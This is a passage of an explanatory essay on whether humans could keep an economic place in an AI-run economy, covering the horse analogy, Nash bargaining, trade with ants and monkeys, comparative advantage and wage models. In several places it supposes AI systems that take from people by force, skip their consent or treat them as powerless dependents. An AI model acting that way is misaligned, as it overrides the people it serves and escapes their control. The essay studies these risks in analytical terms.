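# Can humans keep a place in an AI-dominated economy by negotiating, trading and making agreements?

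## Why people are compared with horses, and what bargaining power means

In an AI-dominated economy, AI systems and the machines they control would do most of the productive work. Economists and AI researchers disagree about what would happen to people in such an economy, and much of the argument goes back to a comparison with horses. Wassily Leontief, an American economist who won the Nobel prize in 1973, made the comparison in a 1983 chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*.

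The blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints the chapter, in which Leontief argues that the steam engine relieved workers of heavy physical effort but made them more valuable, because somebody had to guide the new machinery. Competition among employers for these workers raised wages for two centuries. He thought computers would take over the guiding as well. A machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, so human labour would lose its importance in production as the horse had on the farm, where its role was "first diminished and then eliminated". He rejected the reassurance that a worker who loses a job in one industry must find another elsewhere, writing that it was no truer than the claim that horses displaced from transport and farming must have had some other productive use.

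In *What would "peak human" look like?*, the Berkeley economist Brad DeLong describes the same worry in terms of control. Every machine from the potter's wheel to the jet engine needed something to keep it on course. The human brain had no serious rival for that job, but DeLong fears that it has one now.

### What happened to the horses

Brynjolfsson and McAfee write in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, and that only about three million remained by 1960. The official counts in USDA's *Horses and Mules* support these totals, with 4.3 million animals in 1840, 21.5 million in 1900 and just under three million in 1959. However, growth to 1900 was fivefold, and the number came close to six times the 1840 count only in 1920, when it was 25.2 million.

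Sources also disagree about the peak year, mostly because they count different animals. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a history of the American tractor, puts the peak for all farm horses and mules at 26.7 million in 1918, and the peak for those old enough to work in 1923. A wartime newspaper notice, *Less Horses*, dates the start of the decline to 1915 for farm horses and 1925 for mules. Horses in towns and elsewhere off the farm declined sooner, from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 by 1925. USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) includes these animals and counts each foal as half an animal, which gives a higher total for 1910 (27.2 million) than for 1920 (26.6 million). For farm horses and mules, which were the great majority, 1918 is the best answer.

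The long rise matters as much to the argument as the fall because it happened during an industrial revolution. The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* collects the English evidence. A horse towing a canal boat could move about 50 times the weight it could pull in a cart, and some observers expected canals to make most transport horses redundant. Total demand for horses still held up or grew, because cheap transport meant that far more goods were moved. Railways destroyed the coach trade along their routes. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one did by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the station, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

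The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually do nearly all of a horse's jobs. Even so, the change was slow. Early tractors could plough but could not work among growing crops. White explains in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* that the general-purpose models of the mid-1920s began the wholesale replacement of the horse. By Olmstead and Rhode's figures, tractors supplied about 64 per cent of the pulling power on American farms in 1940, but 53 per cent of farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. By 1960, tractors supplied 97 per cent of the power.

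Horses were replaced because they cost too much to keep. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives the example of a horse that can plough one acre a day and a tractor that can either plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). Leaving an acre to the horse frees the tractor to haul another ten ton-miles. The farmer keeps the horse only if that haulage earns more than the horse's daily upkeep, so even a horse that ploughs well can be replaced. Cheaper feed helped for a while, as the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but horses still needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time. Leontief had already compared feed with wages. Lower wages could delay the replacement of workers, just as smaller rations of oats could delay the replacement of horses, but machines keep improving and wages can fall only so far.

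His forecast has not come true so far. American unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982, while he was issuing these warnings, and has generally stayed well below that level since. Median real wages have not fallen either. This is evidence against his timing, but weaker evidence against the mechanism he described, because demand for horses was also still strong in 1900, seventy years after the Liverpool and Manchester railway opened.

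### Three meanings of "a place"

Leontief noticed one large flaw in his own comparison. He wrote that things would have gone very differently for horses if they had been able to vote and join the Republican or Democratic Party. Congress could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged the cost to the military budget.

The joke distinguishes three meanings of "a place in the economy". A person may earn a wage, which requires somebody to want their work at a price they can live on. A person may live on income from property, such as rent, dividends, interest or the returns on a pension fund's shares. Or a person may have a say in the rules, through a vote, a union, a party or the threat of unrest, and use it to obtain an income that neither work nor property would bring. Someone can have one of these without another. For example, a retired shareholder lives on property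 without earning a wage, and migrant workers often can't vote in the country where they earn theirs.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee reply to Leontief that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. Ownership alone would give most people little protection, though. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5 per cent of total wealth. DeLong asks what would happen to people without property if their work, like the horse's, were no longer worth the cost of their upkeep.

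Leontief proposed a political solution of shorter working hours and income transfers from outside the market. He warned against raising wage rates to make up for the shorter hours, because more expensive labour would lead employers to bring in machines faster. He therefore expected wages to shrink and people to make up the loss through their influence over the rules, which works only if they keep that influence after employers stop needing their labour.

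### Ability and leverage

Horses could not bargain, but people can make offers, understand threats, plan years ahead and organise in large numbers. This ability to bargain is different from leverage, which is what a party can withhold from the other side or the harm it can do to them. The owner of the only well in a dry village can get a good price for water even if he negotiates badly, but once it rains he will get very little, however persuasive he is.

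Economists distinguish between the surplus from an agreement and each party's bargaining power. A party's disagreement point is what it ends up with if the parties fail to agree. The surplus is what the agreement produces beyond the sum of the two disagreement points, and without a surplus, no agreement can make both parties better off. Bargaining power is a party's ability to obtain a larger share of what the agreement produces.

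In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to divide the surplus, based on conditions that a reasonable bargain should satisfy. The parties should leave no gain unclaimed, and if their positions are identical they should come out equal. The result should not depend on the scale on which each party measures its own satisfaction, and it should not change when an option the parties would not have chosen is removed. Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all of these conditions, which is to choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement points. When the parties are dividing money and each values every extra unit equally, this Nash bargaining solution gives each side its disagreement point plus half the surplus.

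Suppose a worker and a firm can produce 100 together. Alone, the worker would get 20 and the firm 50, so the surplus from working together is 30. Splitting it equally gives each side 15 more than it would get alone, which makes the worker's wage 35. Multiplying the two gains confirms this split, since the product is 225 at a wage of 35 but 200 at a wage of 40, where the worker gains 20 and the firm 10.

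Now the firm buys a machine that raises what it can get without the worker to 75. Nothing else changes.

| What the firm gets alone | Surplus | Worker ends with | Firm ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| 75 | 5 | 22.5 | 77.5 |
| 85 | none, so no deal | 20 | 85 |

For each unit the machine adds to what the firm can get alone, the worker gets half a unit less, until the firm can get 80 alone and there is no surplus left to divide. Above 80, the two don't make a deal. In the last row, the firm and the worker have a total of 105, which is more than they produced by working together, but the worker has less than in either of the other rows.

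The worker negotiates equally well throughout, and negotiating better would not have helped much. Even a worker skilled enough to win the whole surplus after the machine arrives would get only 25. Before the machine, a poor negotiator who won just a quarter of the surplus would have got 27.5. Skill determines how the parties divide the surplus, but it cannot enlarge a surplus that the other side's alternatives have reduced.

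Leverage can also come from outside the workplace. If workers use their votes to pass a law that cuts what the firm can get without them from 75 to 60, the surplus becomes 20 and the worker gets 30. A strike that keeps the machine idle could have a similar effect. Leontief's voting horses illustrate how a say in the rules can change the disagreement points. But this works only while the firm has to obey the law or believes that the strike will happen.

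When the firm can get 75 alone, the worker should still accept 22.5, because refusing would bring only 20. That is more than the disagreement point but much less than the 35 the worker got before. For people in general, the corresponding comparison is with the pre-AI baseline, meaning how well off they were before advanced AI. A bargain with AI systems or their owners could make both sides better off than having no deal and still leave people much poorer than they are now.

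Nash's solution also assumes that both parties can refuse a deal, that each keeps its word, and that neither takes what the other has by force. Farmers never needed a horse's consent, and the solution doesn't guarantee that a much stronger party would keep needing consent from humans.

Four views of the human future start from the comparison with horses. According to the capacity argument, people will secure a place in whatever economic system comes next because, unlike horses, they can use language, plan and organise. A second group of writers expects human work to stay worth buying even if AI systems are better at every task, so that trade with people always produces some surplus. Others trust law and property, which already support many people whose labour nobody needs and could do the same for everyone. The most pessimistic writers reply that wages, property rights and votes have all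 depended on the powerful needing people's cooperation, and that people will lose their influence when that need ends.

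## The view that people can be included because they can talk, plan and organise

The capacity argument starts from an explanation of why animals have no say in the human economy. Horses worked in it for centuries and ants live all around it, but nobody makes agreements with either. Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. People cannot make deals with animals, mainly because animals cannot understand an offer, keep a promise or act together to hold out for better terms.
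2. People can do all of these things.
3. AI systems can communicate with people.
4. So AI systems that ran an economy could make deals with people, as people never could with horses or ants.
5. Because they could make such deals, they would, and on terms that people could live on.

The writers closest to this view mostly argue that deals would be possible. But people's livelihoods would depend on whether AI systems made those deals and offered decent terms.

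### Ownership, votes and revolt

In 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee saw many jobs that machines could not yet do, and they expected people to go on wanting some services from other people. But they allowed that demand for human work might shrink overall, as demand for horses did. In that case, they argued, people could choose not to become irrelevant because, unlike horses, they can own capital, vote and revolt.

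Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that individuals hold all the private wealth in capitalist societies, either directly or through bodies such as retirement funds, so people can decide to share it out differently when wages fall. They imagine a "robot dividend" modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which dates from 1976. The state pays part of its oil revenue into the fund, and each October every eligible resident receives a dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014. *What about the horses* adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology to make their own work more productive, and that people own the AI systems.

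The Alaskan fund also depended on a vote, in which Alaskans approved the constitutional amendment behind it by two to one. Voters settle many other economic questions, such as the minimum wage and whether companies like Uber and Airbnb may operate. They might restrict technologies that destroy jobs, although Brynjolfsson and McAfee knew of few explicit limits of this kind. People could also revolt if governments ignored them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee mention the Occupy Wall Street movement and the sometimes violent protests against austerity in Greece, and expect workers to resist more than horses did.

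Language and organisation make all of this possible. A horse can't own a field because it can't claim it, defend that claim in court or sell the field. But the Alaskans also needed oil. Their state was already collecting money from it, and the vote decided how to use some of that money. Voters in a state without oil could have debated just as well, but they would have had no such revenue to share. A robot dividend would also need a government that could collect money from the robots' owners. Some writers doubt that votes and revolts would remain effective once nobody needed workers.

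In this version of the argument, the people who lose their wages make demands of other people, who own the machines and live under the same laws. Pressing those demands gets harder if AI systems themselves control the economy.

### Why people do not trade with ants

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop, begins *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023) with an exchange that sometimes comes up in discussions of advanced AI. One person suggests that AI systems might trade with humanity instead of killing everyone, and another answers that people do not trade with ants. The second person assumes that ants have nothing worth buying, or that people could take whatever they had.

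Grace thinks ants could do a lot of useful work. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to a crack, dig a tunnel for a pipe without anyone digging up the garden, and look for smoke inside a wall. They could also keep other insects off crops, as people have had them do since about the year 400.

She estimates what this labour would cost. An ant eats roughly 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants would need 2 kilograms of food, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises the wage to $5 because the ants might want more than subsistence to give up foraging. She bases their output on meat ants, which strip carcasses. If they take three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small Australian marsupial), they carry away about 70 grams a day. That is more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. A colony could therefore clean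 the cafeteria for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by people costs around $35 an hour in the United States.

The calculation is rough because Grace doesn't say how many ants work on the carcass, so the wage for a million ants may not match the work of one colony. But even if the true cost were several times higher, the ants would charge no more than a human cleaner does for an hour.

People couldn't get this work by force either. Killing the ants would yield only dirt and a few crumbs of food, because their value lies in the work they would do if people could instruct them. Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Ants may also lack the necessary concepts, or the memory to keep a commitment made five minutes earlier. Simple trades would need very little of either, though. If the ants in a house understood that leaving would get them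 a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain.

Grace thinks the main obstacle to trading with ants is that people can't talk to them, and that people and AI systems won't have this problem. A very advanced system might think in ways people cannot follow, but she thinks the two could still make useful trades without sharing all of the system's concepts. Even being able to tell ants "go over there and we won't kill you" would achieve a lot.

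### The traits of a trading partner

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, lists the abilities that matter here in *AI welfare vs. AI rights* (2025), but he applies the list to AI systems. He argues that they can already communicate well and will be able to trade, negotiate, compromise and navigate the legal system. He expects many of them to make long-term plans, act strategically and be at least as intelligent as adult humans. Barnett thinks that AI systems with these traits would need legal freedoms, such as the right to own property and make contracts, rather than the protection by others that animals and children need.

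He took adult humans as his model, so people have every trait on the list. If those traits would qualify AI systems to take part in an economy under human law, they should also qualify people to take part in an economy that AI systems run. In the discussion below the essay, Barnett says he thinks people exploit animals largely because animals cannot negotiate, trade or make credible commitments. But people and AI systems will be able to communicate fluently, so he prefers to compare their relationship to the one between stronger and weaker groups of humans.

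The weakness in turning the list round this way is that each trait is a matter of degree, and whoever runs the legal system decides how much of it is enough. Barnett himself notes that the law in most places bars children from making valid contracts, and that courts can declare an adult incapable of consenting to one. A far more capable AI system might regard adult humans much as adults now regard a bright ten-year-old, who can talk and make plans but cannot sign a mortgage. People would then depend on the AI system's protection and could not bargain for themselves.

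### Communication without bargaining

Readers of Grace's essay replied that people already communicate with many animals and still don't bargain with them. A trained dog understands instructions and rewards, but a film dog gets biscuits no matter how much it earns for its trainer. Where dogs have been uncooperative, people have bred more cooperative ones.

Horses are even harder for this view to explain. They followed reins and spoken commands well enough to plough fields and pull coaches, so they had a large place in the economy without agreeing to anything. They were just as unable to negotiate in 1840 as in 1918 or 1960, so this inability can't explain why their numbers rose and then collapsed. The falling cost of doing the same work with tractors explains the collapse much better. The horses' lack of language does explain why they could do nothing about it. They had no savings to live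 on and could not demand a pension.

Another reply, from one reader, set out what trade with an ant colony would require. People would need a cheap way to talk to the colony, and the colony would have to keep its bargains and reliably do a useful job. There could also be no cheaper way to do that job, such as a machine or an engineered breed of ant that ate less. The reader expected this last condition to fail for trade between AI systems and people, because a sufficiently advanced AI system could build something that did any human job with fewer resources.

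Some economists answer this objection with comparative advantage, which can make trade worthwhile even with a partner who is worse at everything. In *The Obsolescence of the Horse*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Lowenstein uses the domestication of horses to argue that neither such trade nor competition among superintelligent AI systems is likely to protect people.

Grace concedes that, although ants can do many things people can't, AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do eventually. People will then be "less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us". She adds that AI systems could become very powerful before this happens, so people might keep various niche uses for a while. She also thinks a creature that can communicate is rarely completely useless, because even without any skills it can agree to get out of the way and save the other side the trouble of killing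 it.

Some readers considered how much a weaker party could charge for getting out of the way. Suppose the ants in a house can talk, and poisoning them would cost the householder $20. If they offered to leave for $1, both sides would gain. But however well the ants negotiated, they could never get more than $20, and that limit would fall if poison became cheaper. The householder might not even pay $1, because ants that believe they will otherwise be poisoned will leave for nothing.

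A colony that has lived on an empty plot for years does worse when somebody wants to build there. The builder may be willing to give the colony less than the nest is worth to it. But the colony will die without a deal, so it should accept whatever it can get. The deal then leaves it better off than no deal would, but worse off than before the builder came. People who bargained with AI systems could likewise end up worse off than they were before AI.

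### Monkeys that trade

Some animals understand payment, so we can check whether this ability has improved their position. In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) quote Adam Smith's observation that dogs do not swap bones. But they taught six captive capuchins, a South American monkey species, to use small aluminium discs as money. A monkey entered a testing chamber with a budget of discs. An experimenter on each side showed a different food in one hand and held out the other hand empty. The monkey bought a food by putting a disc in that experimenter's empty hand.

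When the researchers changed the prices or the budget, the monkeys adjusted their purchases much as a rational shopper would in economic theory. They could also turn down an experimenter who showed them a larger helping and trade with one who showed a smaller one. Like people, they disliked a loss more than they liked an equal gain.

None of this gave the capuchins any control over the market. Chen and colleagues chose the currency, the foods and the prices, and could close the market whenever they liked. The monkeys had plenty of ordinary food outside the experiments, so trading earned them only sweet extras. The laboratory kept them because its researchers wanted to study them.

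The long-tailed macaques at the Uluwatu temple in Bali have more to bargain with because they steal visitors' belongings. A macaque snatches a visitor's glasses, sandals or phone and keeps the item until someone, usually temple staff, offers food such as an egg, a cracker or a bag of fruit. Leca, Gunst and colleagues (2021) filmed these exchanges over 273 days for *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*. People tried to trade food for 98.7 per cent of the stolen wallets and electronic devices, but only 8.4 per cent of the empty containers, such as camera bags.

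Older macaques have learned which objects are more valuable. When the researchers offered some macaques a choice between a hat or shoe and a phone or pair of glasses, adults took the more valuable object in 70 of 80 trials. Juveniles did so in 45 of 80, which is not clearly better than chance. Adults holding something valuable also waited for more food before returning the object, and more often refused the food they liked least. About 92 per cent of their attempts to barter succeeded.

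The practice has probably lasted for at least 30 years. Leca and colleagues describe it as specific to Uluwatu, although *Cohort dominance rank and “robbing and bartering” among subadult male long-tailed macaques* cites reports of it from other places in Bali.

The macaques have real leverage because they can keep or damage something its owner wants, and they get more when the owner wants it more. But the trade depends on visitors carrying phones and staff being willing to barter. If the temple made visitors leave their belongings in lockers, the trade would end, however skilled the macaques were at bartering. The trade probably isn't why they have a place at the temple either, because the staff feed them fruit and vegetables every day whether or not they trade.

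Neither group of monkeys has secured its position by trading. This is limited evidence about people, because monkeys lack many of the abilities the capacity argument relies on. They can't agree on terms for next year or go to court, and the macaques don't act together to withhold items until they get better food. But the monkeys do show that a creature can understand payment, and even bargain hard, while someone else decides whether the market exists.

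### The cost of a slow partner

Even if an AI system can talk to a person, doing so may not be worth the time. Suppose the system works 100 times as fast as a person. If it asks someone a question and the answer comes 15 minutes later, it could have done 25 hours of human work in that time. It can do other tasks while it waits, as an office worker does while waiting for an email, so much of the delay may not slow it down. The delay does matter when a task can't go ahead without the answer. The system also has to spend time explaining the work and checking the result.

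These costs reduce the surplus. If a person's work would be worth 100 to an AI system and the person needs 60 to live on, there is a surplus of 40 to divide. If explaining, waiting and checking cost the system 30, only 10 remains. If they cost 50, there is no surplus, and the system does better to use a machine or leave the work undone, even when the person is willing, capable and easy to understand.

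Distrust can have the same effect. Some of Grace's readers expected a minority of people to sabotage any arrangement with powerful AI systems. If one worker in a hundred did damage costing 5,000, the average cost per worker would be 50, again more than the 40 available.

Slowness matters much less for some deals than for others. Work on a shared project may need dozens of exchanges a day, while a lease on land needs one agreement and then regular payments. People also put up with slow partners when they have no alternative. Builders wait months for planning permission because they can't lawfully build without it. If AI systems still had to respect ownership and permits, people who owned land or issued permits might therefore go on dealing with those systems long after human workers had become too slow to hire.

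### Possible deals and good terms

Slavery is a better test of the capacity argument than monkeys are, because enslaved people had every ability that the argument relies on. A critic raised the case in the discussion of *AI welfare vs. AI rights*. Slave owners in North America could talk to the people they enslaved and could have made agreements with them. The owners also had something to gain from a deal, because the work was valuable, but they did not need one because law and armed force let them take the work without consent. The critic also pointed out that newborn babies and some cognitively impaired adults cannot negotiate, yet people still protect and care for them.

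Barnett answered that he had never claimed communication was enough. In his view, it makes trade possible as an alternative to violent exploitation, and institutions such as laws, economic structures and cultural norms then largely determine which of the two happens. If animals learned to communicate, he wrote, people would at least have the option of trading peacefully with them, though they might not take it. He gave the examples of large nations, which often trade with small ones instead of invading them, and large companies, which hire low-paid workers instead of enslaving them. In both examples, though, the weaker side has something the stronger side wants, and force would be costly or illegal.

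Barnett argues convincingly that AI systems could make deals with people, but doesn't show that the terms would be good enough to live on. For that, AI systems would have to want something people have that they couldn't get more cheaply by other means, including force. Otherwise they would have to care about people for their own sake, as parents care about a baby with nothing to trade.

People's ability to talk, plan and organise would help them use any leverage they had, but they may end up with very little to withhold. Horses and mules had the opposite problem in 1918, when they still did most of the pulling on American farms. They could have demanded almost anything if they had been able to refuse to work during the spring ploughing, but they had no way to use that leverage.

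## The view that human work will still be worth buying

Some economists think people will always have something to offer, even if AI systems become better than them at every task. They rely on the principle of comparative advantage, which explains why two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them makes everything more efficiently. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than a trading partner would. Even someone who is worse than everybody else at everything has a comparative advantage in something.

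Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) gives the example of Marc, a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway, because time he spends typing is time he can't spend making deals. Hiring the secretary makes sense because there is only one Marc. If he could copy himself for less than a secretary's salary, he would not need a secretary.

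An AI system is easy to copy, but each copy needs computing power, or compute, and the world has a limited amount of it at any moment. Human brains and muscles use none. Smith imagines compute that could be used for either an AI doctor's appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment would be worth $200. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 between them, so it makes sense to employ the human doctor even though the AI is five times better at the job. Smith adds that AI could make society very rich, and that if output per person reached $10 million a year, customers would hardly hesitate to pay $300 for a haircut.

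Smith presents this only as a possibility. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he complained that many readers had missed its condition, which is that people keep good jobs if something limits the total amount of AI without limiting people in the same way.

### Why both sides cite comparative advantage

Suppose an AI system can make 100 units of either of two goods in an hour, while a person can make one unit of the first good or ten of the second. The AI is 100 times better at making the first good but only ten times better at making the second. To make one more unit of the second good, the AI gives up one unit of the first, whereas the person gives up only a tenth of a unit. The person should therefore specialise in the second good, because an hour spent making it adds ten units to total output, compared with one unit for an hour spent on the first.

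The AI system would need six minutes to make the same ten units, so an employer will pay the person at most the price of six minutes of AI time, a tenth of the price of an AI-hour. As long as AI systems also make some of the second good, competition between employers will push the wage up to that limit.

| Price of an AI-hour | Price of one unit of either good | Person's hourly wage | Units the wage buys |
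|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $5 | $50 | 10 |
| $2 | 2 cents | 20 cents | 10 |

The person has a job in both rows, which supports the optimists, but 20 cents an hour may not be enough to live on. Comparative advantage makes the job worth doing at some wage, but it doesn't determine how high that wage is. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes the same objection, that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks while earning a fraction of their current pay.

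But the last column complicates the pessimists' case. The 20 cents buys as much of these two goods as the $50 did, because both have become 250 times cheaper. The worker becomes poorer only when buying things whose prices have fallen less than the price of AI time, such as a home or food grown on scarce land.

The wage therefore depends on how scarce compute is. If there are too few chips for all the valuable things AI could do, users will bid the price of an AI-hour up to $500. If anyone can supply another AI-hour for $2, competition will bring the price down towards $2.

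Some of Smith's readers told him that he had underestimated how cheap compute would become. He replied that comparative advantage would still matter however much compute there was. He argued that more AI makes society richer and that a richer society spends more on the most valuable uses of AI, so the opportunity cost of AI (what it could have earned in its best other use) would rise without limit. Smith is right that comparative advantage never disappears. But the opportunity cost would keep rising only if demand for compute outgrew supply, and comparative advantage doesn't imply that it will.

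### Machines and wages since 1800

Optimists' second argument comes from economic history. In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) points out that machines have taken over almost all the tasks people did in 1800, yet workers' share of national income has stayed at 50 to 60 per cent. He attributes the apparent decline since the 1990s to official figures that miss benefits such as employer health insurance.

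Tabarrok explains this stability by several effects that offset the loss of work to machines:

- Automation makes a product cheaper, so customers either buy much more of it or spend the savings elsewhere. The printing press made each author far more productive, but people wanted so many more books that the number of authors grew. Cheaper food left families with more to spend on clothes and cars.
- Firms invest in more machinery, which raises the output of the people who work with it.
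- Some new machines replace old equipment instead of workers, as when a tractor replaces a horse-drawn plough, and still make goods cheaper.
- New technology creates new tasks, and inventors have a reason to find uses for workers whom automation has made available.

Tabarrok argues that less skilled workers have already faced the kind of general competition that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could bring. This is a reply to the objection that earlier machines each did a few tasks, whereas AGI could do any task a person can. Over three centuries, population growth, cheaper transport and better communications brought tens or hundreds of millions of people into these workers' labour market, including many who were better at everything. The less skilled workers' incomes still rose a great deal. A gifted person who works on an assembly line can't also be teaching at a university, so it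 makes economic sense to leave the assembly line to somebody else.

This is good evidence that people can prosper alongside more able workers, but those workers were expensive. They took about 20 years to raise and train, and they needed food and housing. They also spent their wages on things other people made. An AI system needs only enough income to cover its chips and electricity, so it could undercut people in a way human geniuses never could.

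### Spending that reaches a human hand

In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that demand for human labour would fall to zero only if AI replaced people at every stage of producing every product. The price of a cup of coffee, for example, pays the barista, the roaster, the trucker, the farmer and the people who built the truck.

Albrecht looks at how people spend the money that automation saves them. If AI makes accounting cheaper, its customers will have more to spend on other things. Much of the price of a restaurant meal or a course of therapy goes to workers, but very little of the price of a streaming subscription does. In the past, people have tended to spend their savings on work done by humans. Most American consumer spending went on physical goods in 1929, but about two-thirds now goes on services, which pay a larger share of their value to employees.

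He then supposes that AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy, including law, medicine, logistics and most management. The remaining 15 per cent of spending goes on services such as elder care, live performance and skilled trades, where at least 30 per cent of the price pays for human labour. Workers then receive at least 4.5 per cent of all income (0.15 × 0.30).

Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but it is only as reliable as the 15 and 30 per cent figures he assumes. Showing that demand for labour will stay above zero also doesn't rule out the fate of the horses, because demand for horses never fell to zero either.

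A labour share of 4.5 per cent could still leave workers well off if the economy grew enough. If they receive about 55 per cent of income today, the economy would have to become about 12 times larger for their total pay to stay the same. That would take about 26 years at 10 per cent annual growth, or 14 years at 20 per cent, the rates Smith mentions for an economy with advanced AI. But if the labour share fell that far within ten years, workers would wait years for growth to make up for it.

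Demand for services that people specifically want from other people could support wages more than comparative advantage does. In the example with two goods, AI limits the wage because it can make the same product. That limit disappears if customers won't accept the AI version. Top human chess players, for example, still earn a living even though chess engines play far better and cost much less.

Albrecht gives two kinds of evidence that this demand could grow. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri found that rising incomes account for more than 75 per cent of the long shift in spending from farming to manufacturing to services, and changing prices for much less. Albrecht also cites experiments that the economist Alex Imas uses to support his argument about human-made goods. People were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others could not buy an identical one.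 This exclusivity raised the value of human-made artwork by 44 per cent, but of AI-made artwork by only 21 per cent.

The strongest counterargument that Albrecht discusses comes from the economist Philip Trammell, who expects AI to keep inventing things that compete with human services for people's money. Original Coca-Cola once had half the American soda market, but its share fell below 20 per cent as diet versions, energy drinks and sparkling water multiplied, even though many people still liked it. Human services might lose their share of spending in the same way. They also take up customers' time, so someone who spends an evening at a concert misses the AI entertainment they could have had instead.

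In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) doubts that people will insist on a human touch when AI offers something much better. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the world's best therapists, knows its patient perfectly and is available at any hour. In *Discussion*, a reply to his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give sport as a clearer case of work that AI can't replace, because spectators value the athletes' struggle and achievement.

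Even if such demand lasts, it may not employ everybody. Charles Dillon, in *On comparative advantage and AGI*, notes that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than they kept before the car. Spectators may always want to watch human chess players, but they need far fewer players than there are people in the world.

### What the economic models predict

Restrepo's chapter turns the argument about scarce compute into a formal model. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He also assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output, and that markets are competitive, so workers and owners of compute earn according to what each adds to output.

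He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, would hold back growth if the amount of it stayed fixed. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, although people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

This is consistent with comparative advantage, which, as Restrepo points out, does not require both sides to specialise fully. If only people produced food, say, the food supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and the shortage would eventually make it worth using AI to produce food as well. A large enough producer makes both goods and sets their relative price, as the AI system does in the example with two goods.

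For people whose work AI also does, the wage in the long run is:

wage = A × C

The hourly wage is A × C, where A is what one unit of compute adds to output and C is the compute needed to replace an hour of the person's most compute-intensive work. If that compute could produce $50 of output elsewhere, the wage is $50. Supplementary work that isn't automated pays less than this, because employers would use compute instead if the wage were higher.

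In this model, A settles at a constant. Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, doubling compute eventually about doubles output, so an extra unit adds no more than the one before. Demand for compute rises as society gets richer, as Smith expects, but supply rises just as fast. Restrepo's second model, where AI also does scientific research, supports Smith's claim better. In that model, better technology raises what every unit of compute can produce and, by the same formula, wages, although total output grows even faster.

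In both models the labour share falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second, and that the economy's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Ten billion brains would perform at most 10^28, so workers' share of income could be no more than about one part in 10^26. The share could fall this far without any fall in wages, because almost all the growth would go to the owners of compute.

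How wages get there depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise along the way, although some workers' wages fall temporarily as AI takes over some of their tasks. If compute is already plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as AI learns to do it, and wages can jump up or down. A group of workers is hit hardest when AI learns the last task that only they could do. Someone who earned $300 an hour for a rare skill would suddenly earn $50 if the compute to replace it cost $50 an hour.

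Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, assume that tasks differ in complexity and that technology lets machines do increasingly complex ones. In their model, wages depend on how fast automation advances compared with investment in capital such as machinery. If there are always enough tasks too complex to automate, wages may rise forever. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then, if automation advances so quickly that there is too little capital for displaced workers to use.

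According to Smith's account of the paper, human labour remains a valuable complement to machines until they take over the last task. It then suddenly becomes a poor substitute for them, and wages fall a long way, but not to zero. A good outcome can therefore depend on there still being a few tasks that only people can do.

Restrepo, by contrast, concludes that total wages in an AGI economy would be at least as high as in an economy with no automation by computers. If they were lower, the economy could produce more by moving some workers to a zone without AI, where they would work as they did before such automation. A competitive economy would already have made any such gain. His comparison differs from that of Korinek and Suh, who describe a fall from the high wages that scarce human skills earn just before full automation. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would benefit from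 moving from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one. They add that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their labour adds.

### Automation that no longer needs workers' savings

Workers' savings help pay for new machines, so very rapid automation could undermine itself by cutting the wages those savings come from. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, October 2026 draft) models the point at which lost wages no longer constrain automation.

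They treat AI as "artificial labour" that does the work of employees but that investors can own and accumulate like machinery. Its owners save part of the income it earns. "Breakaway" happens when savings from artificial labour and ordinary capital cover all the investment needed to keep automating. This can happen while people still do a substantial part of the work.

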